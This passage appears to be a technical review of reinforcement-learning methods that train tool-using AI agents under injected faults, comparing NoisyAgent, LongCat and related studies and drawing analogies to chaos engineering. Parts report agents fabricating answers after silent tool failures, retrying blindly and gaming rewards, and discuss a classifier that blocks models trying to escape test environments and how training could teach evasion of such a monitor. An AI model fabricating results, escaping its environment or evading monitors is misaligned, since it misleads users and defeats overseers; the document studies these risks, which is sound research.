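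An agent can have a small gap because it handles faults well or because it fails with or without them. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B, the smaller of the two models in the experiments, completed 1.75% of travel tasks in clean conditions and 0.75% with the test benchmark's faults. That one-point gap would have counted as robust under the rule. The untrained model's gap was below five points in four of the six domains that Chen and colleagues tested. Starting training with a clean stage helps prevent this error, but a minimum success rate on clean rollouts would be a simple and more reliable safeguard.

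Chance can also push the measured gap below the threshold. The paper's appendix gives a batch of 512 rollouts, 32 for each of 16 tasks. If a tenth of them are perturbed and about half of all rollouts succeed, the gap measured in one batch has a standard error of about seven points. For an agent with a true gap of ten points, the measured gap would fall below the five-point threshold about a quarter of the time. The main text gives a batch four times as large, which would cut that to about 9%. The problem is worst early in training, when few rollouts contain faults. Averaging the gap over several batches would reduce the error, but the paper doesn't specify whether the software does this.

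### Automatic domain randomization

OpenAI used a similar idea in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The hand learned in a simulator, and a policy that works under one setting for friction or weight may fail on a real robot. A common remedy is domain randomization, which draws such settings at random from a range likely to include the real values. But a wide range can be too hard at the start of training, and somebody has to choose it.

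OpenAI's automatic domain randomization lets the range grow:

1. Each setting starts with a narrow range or a single value.
2. In some rollouts, the software fixes one setting at the edge of its range and draws the others at random.
3. It collects the results from that edge until it has enough for an average.
4. If average performance is above an upper threshold, the software widens the range at that edge. If it is below a lower threshold, the software narrows the range. Between the two, it leaves the range alone.

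In a hypothetical example of this method applied to tool faults, the agent trains on failure rates drawn from 0% to 5%, and the software tests it at exactly 5%. If the agent completes more than 80% of the test tasks, the upper limit rises to 6%, and if it completes fewer than 40%, the limit falls to 4%.

Unlike NoisyAgent's rule, this one measures the agent's performance at the hardest level it has reached. Easy rollouts therefore can't hide a weakness at that level, and an agent that always fails would never pass. But the rule doesn't separate failures caused by the fault from failures on tasks that were already hard, a distinction that NoisyAgent's clean rollouts make possible.

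*DenoiseRL* (2026) both raises and lowers difficulty while training language models, but it uses reasoning problems without tool faults. The model has to continue from the opening part of a failed solution and still reach the right answer. The software lengthens this part if the model recovers more often than a target rate and shortens it if the model recovers less often. It adjusts the length separately for each problem.

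*Bench2Robust* (2026) introduces harder tool problems in five phases and moves to the next phase when a diagnostic measure crosses a threshold, such as how often the agent escalates in a certain type of scenario. The method doesn't treat crossing the threshold as proof that the agent has mastered the phase. It also mixes clean and perturbed rollouts, and it needs a penalty that keeps the model's behaviour close to that of a reference model. Without the penalty, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations as the agent began to repeat itself. NoisyAgent set the same penalty to zero and trained for 100 steps, so the risk of collapse seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

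### NoisyAgent's results

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They compared NoisyAgent with three methods that train only on clean rollouts, including GSPO, the GRPO variant that NoisyAgent builds on.

The clean tests were τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service in retail, airlines and telecoms, and VitaBench, which covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. AgentNoiseBench provided versions of both with user and tool faults. NoisyAgent had the highest average score in every domain, for both models, with and without faults. Taking a simple average across the six domains gives these success rates:

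| Model | Training | Clean tests | Tests with faults | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 19.3% | 14.9% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSPO, clean only | 28.6% | 22.1% | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 28.7% | 21.5% | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | GSPO, clean only | 35.9% | 27.5% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% | 5.6 |

Clean training improved both success rates but widened the gap between them. (Gaps are calculated from unrounded averages.) On the tests with faults, NoisyAgent beat GSPO by about four points for the smaller model and five for the larger one. It was one to two points better on the clean tests, so training with faults did not weaken the agent's ordinary skills in these experiments.

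The result in retail was less encouraging than the averages. The 8B model's gap there was 11.2 points both before training and after NoisyAgent. Because the model completed more tasks overall, faults now reduced its successes by 24% relative to clean runs, down from 32%. But the gap was still far above the training rule's five-point threshold for adaptation. The 32B model's gap in retail was 17.1 points after training.

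On retail tasks with faults, the 8B NoisyAgent model also made fewer tool calls than the GSPO agent (11.4 per rollout, compared with 13.7) and wrote about twice as much text to the customer. In one example, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse while some tool calls failed. The untrained model found the orders and got the customer's confirmation, but then started recommending desk lamps without processing the return. The NoisyAgent model completed both returns. In 78% of the 23 tasks in this domain that NoisyAgent solved and the untrained model did not, the untrained model likewise gathered the information but failed to take the crucial action. Comparing NoisyAgent with the untrained model can't separate the effect of faults from the effect of reinforcement learning in general, since the GSPO agent might also have learned to complete these tasks.

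NoisyAgent's results call for caution for two other reasons. Eight of its twelve authors also helped build AgentNoiseBench, the benchmark used to test it, so the faults in training probably resemble those in the test more than they resemble a real outage. Also, the main text describes training in synthetic environments, but the appendix lists τ²-Bench and VitaBench tasks as training data for the main results. The comparison between the trained models is still fair because they all used the same tasks, but their absolute scores are weaker evidence of how they would do on new tasks.

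### Gradual and fixed faults

To test each part of NoisyAgent, Chen and colleagues removed one at a time. They did this only for the 8B model on food delivery:

| Training | Clean test | Test with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Full NoisyAgent | 22.25% | 21.50% |
| Faults of fixed difficulty | 21.50% | 20.00% |
| No faults | 21.25% | 16.00% |
| Faults in every rollout | 14.75% | 13.25% |
| No reinforcement learning | 13.75% | 11.75% |

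Training with gradually increasing faults scored 1.5 points higher than training with fixed faults on the test with faults. Chen and colleagues conclude that the schedule makes training more effective and stable, but the evidence is weak. The scores are multiples of 0.25 points, which fits 100 tasks with four attempts each. That would mean the gradual version completed 86 of 400 attempts and the fixed version 80. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a difference of about that size or larger more than half the time. The paper also reports only one comparison, and two training runs of the same method can end with different scores.

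The evidence for keeping some clean rollouts is much stronger. Putting faults in every rollout lowered the success rate by more than eight points, or 33 successes in 400 attempts. The agent ended up barely better than before training and worse than one trained without faults. The cause still isn't certain, because the usual schedule depends on the robustness gap, which can't be measured without clean rollouts, and the paper doesn't describe what replaced that schedule.

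Training with faults of fixed severity, while keeping a share of the training fault-free, did four points better than training with no faults. That is most of the full method's advantage. For this one model and domain, mixing faults into the training seems to matter much more than raising their severity gradually.

### LongCat and solvable tasks

Meituan had already used a similar method on a much larger model. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, published in January 2026, describes a model with 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active at a time. Part of the model's training added unclear user requests and faulty tools, starting with mild problems. Meituan measured the gap in the model's performance between perfect and imperfect conditions on the same task, and made the faults harder and more varied as the model coped with the current level. The report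 gives no threshold for increasing the difficulty and no fault rates.

The team also required that faults leave every task solvable. Suppose a customer wants to book a hotel and the booking tool fails for the whole rollout. An agent that makes every correct choice still gets a reward of zero. If all the rollouts in its group have the same fault, they all get zero and the agent learns nothing from them. If only some have the fault, the result is worse, because the blocked rollouts get negative advantages and training discourages correct choices. A brief failure, or one the agent can get around with another tool, avoids this problem.

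The report compares the model before reinforcement learning with versions trained with and without faults:

| Test | Before | Trained without faults | Trained with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with faults | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench with faults | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Training a large model with faults added 7.2 points on the faulty version of VitaBench and 4.9 on that of τ²-Bench, while the clean scores rose slightly. But the gap between clean and faulty scores on τ²-Bench was 21.1 points after this training, about the same as the 20.0 before reinforcement learning began, because the model had improved by similar amounts with and without faults. The gap also stayed about the same for NoisyAgent in retail.

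The LongCat team did not test faults of fixed severity, so its results support training with faults but do not show whether raising their severity gradually helped. The results also do not independently confirm NoisyAgent, because several NoisyAgent authors work at Meituan, which develops LongCat, and the two methods share a central idea, robustness measure and clean benchmarks.

### A fixed failure rate

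In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (March 2026), Wu, Sun and colleagues kept the failure rate constant throughout each training run. Their agents planned trips with tools that searched for flights, hotels and other details, and a plan succeeded only if it met every requirement, such as the budget. For this experiment, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters and gave each tool call a fixed chance of returning a message saying the tool was unavailable. They varied that chance from 0% to 10% across runs, then tested every model with tools that always worked.

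Fault rates up to 5% made little difference to the final success rate. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and the model did clearly worse on every measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that frequent failures kept the agent from completing enough plans to learn from.

Because the fault rate applies to every call, even a 10% rate makes a failure likely over a whole rollout. The successful example plans that the researchers used to prepare their models averaged 9.2 tool calls. In a rollout of that length, a 5% rate gives a 38% chance of at least one failure, and a 10% rate gives a 62% chance. Every rollout was exposed to this risk, and no share was kept fault-free. NoisyAgent also did badly when every rollout contained faults, so the two studies are consistent, although they used different tasks and faults.

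The wording of the error may have made the task harder. A message that a tool is not available suggests that the agent should stop using it, but the next call would usually have worked. An agent that believed the message could stop searching for hotels and be unable to complete the plan.

The agents were tested only with working tools, so the result shows how training with faults affected performance under ordinary conditions. It doesn't show whether the agent trained at a 5% fault rate got better at handling failures, or whether the one trained at 10% gained some robustness in return for its lower score. Each rate also stayed fixed throughout training, so the result can't show whether the same model could have reached 10% safely by starting lower.

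*Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) uses a higher fault rate, 25% per call, so about three-quarters of rollouts contain at least one fault. The mix of faults is also more varied. Brief errors that a retry may fix make up 45%, and rate limits, under which every call fails until the agent has waited long enough, make up 15%. Another 15% are old data, 15% are lists cut short, and 10% are outages that last for the rest of the rollout. These proportions shift for tools to which some types do not apply. An outage may break LongCat's rule on solvable tasks unless the agent has another way to finish.

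The study also tests whether rewards depend more on which faults the agent happens to get or on what it does. For each diagnostic task, the agent attempts each of eight different fault sequences eight times. If rewards vary more between sequences than within them, the outcome depends mostly on the faults. NoisyAgent's separate groups only partly remove this effect, because one perturbed rollout may contain a single error while another contains five.

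### Random perturbations without a schedule

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present a test of tool-using agents and a training method that has no stages. They altered 199 short tasks in 22 ways, most of which they traced to problems reported in real software. Some alterations add typing errors to the user's request, some add a second tool with the same name, and some give tools misleading names or descriptions. The remaining six make the agent's first tool call fail, for example with a timeout.

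Their training method, ToolRL-DR, uses the first 16 of these alterations and draws them uniformly at random from the start of training. It leaves out the six runtime failures because the training data consists of fixed examples and the agent never sees a tool respond. The researchers trained one 3B model on perturbed examples only and another on a roughly even mix of clean and perturbed examples. They compared both with a published model trained on clean examples.

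| Training examples | Clean test | Average over altered tests | Drop under runtime failures, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 63.8% | 40.4% | 31.5 |
| Half perturbed | 65.8% | 46.1% | 23.2 |
| All perturbed | 64.3% | 46.3% | 23.1 |

Both perturbed versions improved on the altered tests and did no worse on the clean ones. This seems to contradict NoisyAgent's result, where putting faults in every rollout did great damage, but the results probably differ because the faults do. A misspelled request or a misleading tool name makes a single decision harder, but the agent still has all the information it needs. In a long rollout, a failed or false tool result can spoil everything that comes after it. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that an agent can start training with severe tool failures.

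Both models also handled runtime failures better, though they had never trained on any. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models retrying more often. On the six runtime failures, the clean-trained model failed 808 times and made no second call in 380 of those cases. The model trained only on perturbed examples failed 702 times and made no second call in about 240. It made about 34 more wrong calls than the clean-trained model, so it was more persistent but not more accurate.

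The test rewards this persistence by counting a second call to the correct tool as a success, even after an error about missing authorisation. In a real system, repeating the call without new credentials would normally fail. An agent that retries after every error can do well on this test and still add to the retry storms that keep an overloaded service down.

### Tasks built from failures

SENTINEL, which Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, describe, changes the content of the training tasks in response to the agent's mistakes. After every fixed number of rollouts, the system does the following:

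1. A language model reads a sample of failed and successful rollouts and lists the errors that keep recurring. The successes help it avoid asking for practice the agent no longer needs.
2. It compares these errors with its records from earlier rounds. An error that persists gets a higher priority, and one that has disappeared gets a lower one.
3. A second part of the system works out a series of tool calls that achieves some realistic goal, and runs them to check that they work.
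4. It turns those calls into a customer's request that is likely to provoke the error. If the agent keeps choosing the wrong version of a product, the new request might involve two items with similar names that differ only in colour.
5. The agent trains on the new tasks alongside the original ones.

The system runs a correct series of calls before it writes the request, so at least one solution exists. This guarantees solvability more directly than checking a task after making it harder.

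SENTINEL raised a 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate on the retail part of τ²-Bench from 66.4% to 74.9%. It also did better than reinforcement learning on general synthetic tasks, which suggests that choosing tasks based on the agent's failures has some value beyond that of more training.

The errors in SENTINEL come from the agent itself, not from injected tool faults. Its approach could still help with fault training, because a single scale from mild to severe may not match what a particular agent finds difficult. For example, an agent that handles long outages well but trusts every stale result needs more practice with stale data and no increase in other faults. NoisyAgent partly addresses this by using a separate gap for each fault type, but it raises the severity of the types the agent already handles and does not seek out new cases of the types it doesn't.

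### Comparing the schedules directly

A direct test would train the same model in three ways with the same amount of computation. One version would face gradually increasing faults, another faults at a constant moderate level, and the third the most severe faults from the beginning. None of the main experiments described here does this:

| Experiment | What it compares | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
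| NoisyAgent's ablation | no faults, fixed difficulty, gradual increase, faults in every rollout | clean and faulty tasks |
| LongCat | no faults, gradual increase | clean and faulty tasks |
| Wu and colleagues | fixed rates from 0% to 10% | clean tasks |
| ToolRL-DR | no, half or all perturbed examples | clean and altered tasks |

NoisyAgent's ablation comes closest to a fair test of gradual widening, but it lacks a version that starts at full severity while keeping half the rollouts clean. NoisyAgent also doesn't specify how difficult the fixed faults were. If they were mild, the gradual version may have won because it eventually reached harder faults, rather than because of the order in which it reached them.

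Giving each version the same number of training steps would not equalize computation either. On retail tasks, the untrained 8B model made 7.1 tool calls per rollout in clean conditions and 13.9 with faults. It also generated about 43% more text with faults, counting both reasoning and replies. A version trained with severe faults from the beginning would therefore use more computation per step, so researchers should match the versions by total text generated.

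Reliably detecting a difference between 20.0% and 21.5% would also require far larger tests. An 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level would take about 11,000 independent attempts for each version, compared with the 400 that NoisyAgent's scores imply. Each version would need several training runs, and one run of NoisyAgent takes three to five days on 32 or 64 specialised processors.

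## Which parts of the practice carry over to a system that learns?

Researchers already apply chaos engineering to agents, but mainly to test them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) claims to be the first to use its principles systematically to evaluate language-model agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) discusses the practice alongside AgentChaos and MAS-FIRE, two tools that inject faults into agent systems. The agent's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed during such a test, so the agent is like any other finished software.

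The link to chaos engineering is looser for training, which changes the weights. In their paper on NoisyAgent, Chen and colleagues never mention chaos engineering and say they were inspired by random perturbations in reinforcement learning. The matches in the following table are therefore inferences from how the two methods work.

### The parts side by side

| Chaos engineering | Training under faults | Match |
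|---|---|---|
| Control group | Clean rollouts of the same tasks | Close |
| Steady state | Success rate on clean rollouts | Partial |
| Magnitude | How often faults occur within a rollout | Partial |
| Magnitude | Kind of fault | False |
| Cap on experimental traffic | Cap on the share of perturbed rollouts | Partial |
| Blast radius | Share of perturbed rollouts | False |

Within one training step, clean rollouts make an excellent control group because they use the same model and tasks as the perturbed ones, whereas Netflix has to compare different customers. Across steps the comparison is weaker, because the agent that produces the next clean rollouts has already learned from the perturbed ones. In NoisyAgent's ablation, the agent trained with faults in every rollout had a gap of only 1.5 points, which would satisfy the widening rule, but an agent trained without faults did better on both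 the clean and the faulty test. To detect that kind of damage, researchers need a second model that never trains on faults, which requires a whole extra training run.

The idea of a steady state carries over less well. Netflix's service is healthy before an experiment begins, and Basiri and colleagues give 99.99% availability as an example of how to express that. The smaller NoisyAgent model failed most clean tasks before training, and training was meant to change that. A fall in the clean success rate is still a useful warning, but there is no established normal level to compare the rate with.

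Raising the frequency of faults is partly like raising their magnitude, since the same rollout becomes more difficult, but each fault is only as strong as before. Changing the kind of fault is different, because a stale price is not a stronger version of a timeout. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP-Injector, a fault injector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The injector has separate settings for what goes wrong, how long the fault lasts and which calls it affects.

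The two caps serve different purposes. Netflix's limit of 5% of a region's traffic protects customers, so raising it would put more of them at risk even if engineers learned more. NoisyAgent's limit of 50% keeps enough practice without faults in the training data. The right value for that limit is whichever produces the best agent, but Chen and colleagues compared their cap only with faults in every rollout.

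Blast radius is the most misleading parallel between chaos engineering and training. When Netflix injects a fault for 1% of users, the other 99% should be unaffected. In training, a fault injected into 1% of rollouts changes the weights that every later rollout uses. The share of rollouts with faults therefore controls how much the agent practises on faults, but it doesn't confine the effects of that practice to those rollouts.

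### Repair and learning

When a chaos experiment reveals a weakness, *Principles of Chaos Engineering* treats it as a target for improvement. Somebody then has to find the cause and fix it. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025), in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, report that this step is still manual even where tools run the experiments automatically, which is why they built ChaosEater. The service does not learn from the experiment, so if engineers run it again without changing anything, they should get roughly the same result.

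In training, a perturbed rollout both tests the agent and changes it. The software makes the choices in well-rewarded rollouts more likely, including choices that worked for a bad reason, and nobody diagnoses the failure first. An engineer reviewing a code change would probably object to repeating every failed call immediately, even when a server has refused access, but an agent can learn to do this if injected errors always disappear on the next call.

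Unlike Gallery, the agent can also learn patterns in the injected faults. If every injected error has the same wording, the agent may learn how to respond to that wording but not how to handle broken tools in general. NoisyAgent probably reduces this risk by using a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to introduce the perturbations, since the model's faults should vary more than those from a fixed list.

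A pass also goes out of date faster in training. A chaos result loses value as engineers change the software, while every training update changes the agent itself. Chen and colleagues tested their agent every five steps, with four rollouts per task in both clean and faulty conditions. These evaluations are the closest thing in training to a chaos experiment, because the weights stay fixed during the test, the team can state a hypothesis beforehand, and a pass is evidence about that version of the agent.

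### Why training needs failures

Chaos engineers should expect their system to pass an experiment, because they fix known weaknesses first. But a training task that the agent always passes is useless, at least under the group-relative methods that NoisyAgent builds on. If every rollout in a group succeeds, every reward equals the group's average, so all the advantages are zero and the weights don't change. The same happens if every rollout fails. Chen and colleagues discard both kinds of group.

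Suppose rewards are 1 or 0 and the agent succeeds with probability p. Ignoring signs, the average advantage is then 2√(p(1 − p)).

| Chance of success | Average size of advantage | Groups of 32 in which all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | almost none |
| 90% | 0.6 | 3% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 72% |

An engineer about to experiment on customers would be happy with a 99% chance of a pass. In training, most groups at that success rate would be discarded because every attempt in them would pass. The table is symmetrical, so at a 1% chance of success, 72% of groups would fail completely and be equally useless.

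This doesn't make NoisyAgent's widening rule wrong, because the rule measures whether faults still lower the agent's success rate, not whether the agent passes. If an agent completes half its tasks with or without faults, the gap between the two success rates is zero. The agent can still learn a lot about the tasks from its rollouts, but little more about those faults, which is a good reason to make the faults harder.

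### Whether caution has a purpose

O'Reilly's chapter *Minimize Blast Radius* opens with the Chernobyl disaster, which began with an attempt to verify a backup power source for coolant pumps. Nothing comparable can happen when an agent trains on simulated customers and tools. A failed rollout wastes some computation, and the agent may learn something bad from it. If the damage is serious, the team can restore a saved copy of the model, whereas chaos engineers can't undo a disruption that real customers have already experienced.

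Since slow widening protects nobody in training, there is a good case for starting with severe faults. Every training step spent on faults the agent already handles could have gone to harder ones. NoisyAgent's gradual schedule also had no clear advantage over faults of fixed difficulty.

But a saved copy helps only if the team notices the damage. Removing the faults does not undo what the agent learned from them, much as a metastable failure outlasts its trigger, and the robustness gap can look healthy in a damaged agent. Going back also wastes training time. At NoisyAgent's pace, a team that discovers a problem 20 steps late and goes back loses 14 to 24 hours on all its processors. The agent also learns nothing from faults so severe that whole groups fail, however safe the environment is.

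Live tools are also an exception. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that tests agents by altering what their tools return. Mazumder and Lia warn that its clean runs make real calls, and they intend it for servers that are read-only or isolated from anything important. Training an agent by having it issue real refunds would again expose customers to harm, and Netflix's reasons for caution would apply in full.

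On balance, caution is useful in training mostly because it preserves useful practice. NoisyAgent's ablation supports limiting the share of perturbed rollouts much more strongly than it supports raising difficulty slowly, though a larger study could change that conclusion.

### Which faults are harder

A schedule from mild to severe also assumes that faults have a single order of severity, and AgentCheck gives some evidence that they don't. Mazumder and Lia run an agent with working tools and record every tool response, then run it again with one response replaced by a fault. They tested five agents, built from four models, on 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve fault types. The table gives passes out of ten for the eight types that don't involve an attack.

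| Fault | Mean of five agents | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 8.6 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Server error | 9.4 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Permission denied | 8.8 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Renamed or missing field | 10.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stale data | 5.0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Contradictory data | 5.2 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Answer to a different question | 4.6 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Empty result | 4.2 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

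The averages suggest a curriculum with tool errors first and corrupted data later, but individual agents don't fit it as well. An empty result was the easiest kind of corrupted data for DeepSeek and the hardest, or joint hardest, for Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. If the scenarios were independent, chance would produce a difference as large as nine passes against one only about once in 900 comparisons. Llama passed seven of ten contradiction scenarios and three of ten timeout scenarios, but that difference could easily be luck. When Mazumder and Lia ran Llama again without any fix, it passed five server-error scenarios instead of eight.

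Even the broad split between tool errors and corrupted data is tentative. Mazumder and Lia wrote all the corrupted-data scenarios themselves but adapted most of the tool-error scenarios from an existing benchmark, so the ones they wrote may just be harder. They say readers should treat the finding as a hypothesis. An agent can also pass without finishing the task. After a timeout, it only has to admit that the tool failed and not make up an answer.

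How long a fault lasts can matter as much as its type. An automatic retry raised Llama's passes from three to ten both on timeouts and on permission denials. The result for permission denials is artificial because AgentCheck alters only one call, so the retry receives the real response, whereas a server that refuses access would normally keep refusing. On stale data, the retry did not help, and passes fell from four to three.

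### Faults that return no error

Stale data are hard to handle because nothing indicates that they are wrong. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, call a failure silent when the system returns an incorrect, unsupported or outdated result without detecting it. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, compared silent and visible faults in 2,100 runs with four agents. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, uses a real file system and real databases. It scores each answer as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication, which is a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent presents as fact.

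| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Which of these faults is hardest depends on the measure. Agents give by far the fewest correct answers after a permission denial, but they fabricate most when data are partial. Permission denials would therefore be the harder fault under a training reward that counts only finished tasks, and partial data would be harder under one that mainly penalises invented answers.

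In one run, an agent read a file that came back with half its rows missing. It added up the rest and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. To check that the returned content caused such errors, Kaynar and colleagues altered the same call in three ways. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. The type of fault explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%. This supports the paper's conclusion that the type of fault determines how an agent fails more than the model does, but most of the variation came from something else.

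Remedies for visible faults worked poorly on silent ones. An instruction never to invent data reduced fabrication after permission denials from 15% to 6%, but after partial data the rate was 40% with the instruction and 38% without it. A second model that supervised the agent stepped in only after an error, so it never acted in 224 of its 324 runs with partial data. None of these experiments trained an agent, but they give some reason to doubt that practice on timeouts would teach an agent to spot missing rows.

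How hard a fault is also depends on what the agent can do about it. When Kaynar and colleagues let DeepSeek-V4 change the permissions on a blocked file, its rate of correct answers after permission denials rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, though the fault was the same.

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, reports an even higher rate of silent failure. Four models received responses that looked successful but contained no usable data, and in 56.6% of valid runs they treated the response as a real result. This figure probably overstates the problem, because Singh counts "no transactions found" as a fabrication, but a working database also returns an empty list when there are no transactions. Unless the agent has another way to check, it can't tell a failure from a correct empty result, and training it to distrust every empty list would create a new fault.

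Suresh Babu and Agrawal argue that each kind of failure needs its own response, such as a retry after a timeout, fresh data after a stale result and a cross-check after a contradiction. On their benchmark of 100 tasks, a system that matched its response to the failure and had one recovery attempt succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 85.3% for retrying alone and 88.2% for planning again from the start. They built the benchmark around these kinds of failure, so the margin may be smaller elsewhere, but the result still supports treating recovery from each kind of fault as a separate skill.

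### Larger models

Model size may not be a reliable guide to the starting fault level. Iannillo and colleagues tested two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks, using a mix of faults based on problems reported in 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools. The faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one.

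The result is weaker than the claim in the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". The estimated difference in the share of the score retained was −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Since the agents kept only about 0.4 of their score on average, that interval includes large effects in both directions. The larger model also had more faults per run, 4.6 compared with 3.9.

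NoisyAgent's figures are consistent with the result, though. Before NoisyAgent's training, faults reduced the 8B model's successes by 23% and the 32B model's by 25%, averaged over the six domains, so the larger model was no more robust in these tests. After the training, the reductions were 14% and 15%.

Other comparisons of larger and smaller models gave mixed results. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B gave more correct answers than the 8B version (33.0% compared with 18.9%) and fabricated fewer. Singh found almost no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, while Llama 3.3 70B did much better than Llama 3.1 8B. A high recovery rate doesn't rule out fabrication. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, but fabricated more than three times as often. None of these studies tested the most capable current models, so it is safest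 to measure each agent's tolerance rather than infer it from the agent's size.

### What "one step harder" can mean

For tool faults, NoisyAgent defines a harder level as one that alters results more often. How much harder this makes the task depends on how long each fault lasts. Suppose a task needs ten successful tool calls and the agent tries each up to three times. If every attempt fails independently, raising the failure rate from 10% to 20% raises the share of rollouts in which some call fails all three times from 1% to 8%. If a call that fails once keeps failing, that share rises from 65% to 89%, and those rollouts are blocked unless the agent can find another route.

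Duration can also increase in steps, from one failed call to three and then to an outage for the rest of the rollout. But waiting or retrying won't help with that last outage, so the agent has to switch tools or report the failure. It makes more sense to treat a permanent outage as a new kind of fault than as a longer one.

Silent faults need a scale based on how easy they are to notice. In one AgentCheck scenario, a user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of about 1.43 billion. The year in the response is the only clue, and three of the five agents ignored it. An easier version could add a warning that the figure is old. A harder version could remove the year, but only if the agent had a second source to check. Without one, the agent would have no reason to doubt the number, and the task would be unfair.

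*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) sorts its faults into categories and leaves a continuous scale and combinations of faults to future work. Until such a scale exists, "one step harder" has a clear meaning only within one kind of fault. To make a fault harder, a team can change one setting, such as frequency, duration or the number of clues, and check that the current agent does worse on a measure chosen beforehand. That measure should include fabrication as well as completed tasks, because ranking faults by one can give the opposite order from ranking them by the other. A new kind of fault should start at its own easiest level, however far the agent has progressed with the others.

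The team still has to decide how much practice each kind of fault deserves. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* suggests prioritising events by potential impact or estimated frequency, and for tool faults the two criteria could give different rankings. Of the reported failures that Iannillo and colleagues used to build their mix of faults, 71% were explicit errors and 19% were wrong or malformed results. The second figure is probably too low, because people don't always notice these failures and so don't report them.

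## When should training lower the fault level or stop?

Engineers abort a chaos experiment by removing the fault. In training, "abort" could mean ending one rollout, making the faults milder, or halting the whole run, and each suits a different problem. A team that halts the run whenever an agent gets stuck is unlikely to finish training. If the agent has already learned something harmful, making the faults milder won't remove it from the weights.

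| Action | Signal | What happens | When to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one rollout | The agent uses up its budget of time, calls or text, or a monitor flags a forbidden action | That rollout stops and the others continue | At once after a used-up budget; after a person has checked if a monitor raised the flag |
| Lower the fault level | Too many groups fail completely under faults, though the agent can do the same tasks without them | That kind of fault returns to its previous level | When the agent passes the lower level again |
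| Halt the run | Clean success falls, the agent games its reward, or it acts outside the training environment | Training stops updating the weights | When somebody has fixed the cause, from a copy saved before the damage |

Chen and colleagues publish a rule only for making faults harder, so the table is a proposal based on other work and does not describe current practice.

### Ending one rollout

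An agent that encounters a fault may keep trying until something stops it. Suresh Babu and Agrawal limit the number of recovery attempts, the time, the cost and the depth of recovery, and they let their system terminate or escalate a task. They designed these limits for deployed agents, but they would also work in training.

Training software also needs a rule for scoring rollouts it has cut off. Wu and colleagues include an overlong rollout when calculating its group's average and spread, but do not train the model to make that rollout's choices more or less likely. Suppose that in a group of eight, four rollouts succeed, three fail, and one runs over the limit and scores zero. Each success then gets an advantage of +1 and each ordinary failure gets −1. If the software ignored the overlong rollout completely, those advantages would be +0.87 and −1.15.

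This keeps a rollout with no proper ending from distorting the update, but it also means that an agent that retries until the limit gets no penalty, while one that honestly reports a broken tool gets a negative advantage. When faults are frequent, training could therefore favour endless retries. A small reward for honest reports would help, but too large a reward might teach the agent to give up on tasks it could finish.

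Rollouts that a monitor ends are harder to score. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for its tests of Claude models. If a model appears to be trying to escape the test environment, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning and modified it so that the model would have no incentive to evade it, but the paper does not explain how. If flagged rollouts get a low reward and similar unflagged ones do not, training favours whatever helped the agent avoid being flagged. Leaving flagged rollouts out of the update would avoid this, but the agent would then learn nothing from being stopped.

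### Where learning stops

A team should lower the fault level when faults are too severe for the agent to learn from. Group-relative training makes this fairly easy to detect, because groups in which every rollout fails leave the weights unchanged.

How often this happens depends on the group's size and the agent's success rate. NoisyAgent's main setup uses 64 rollouts per task and groups clean and perturbed rollouts separately. The perturbed group has about six rollouts if 10% are perturbed, and 32 at the 50% cap. The table shows the chance that every rollout in the perturbed group fails.

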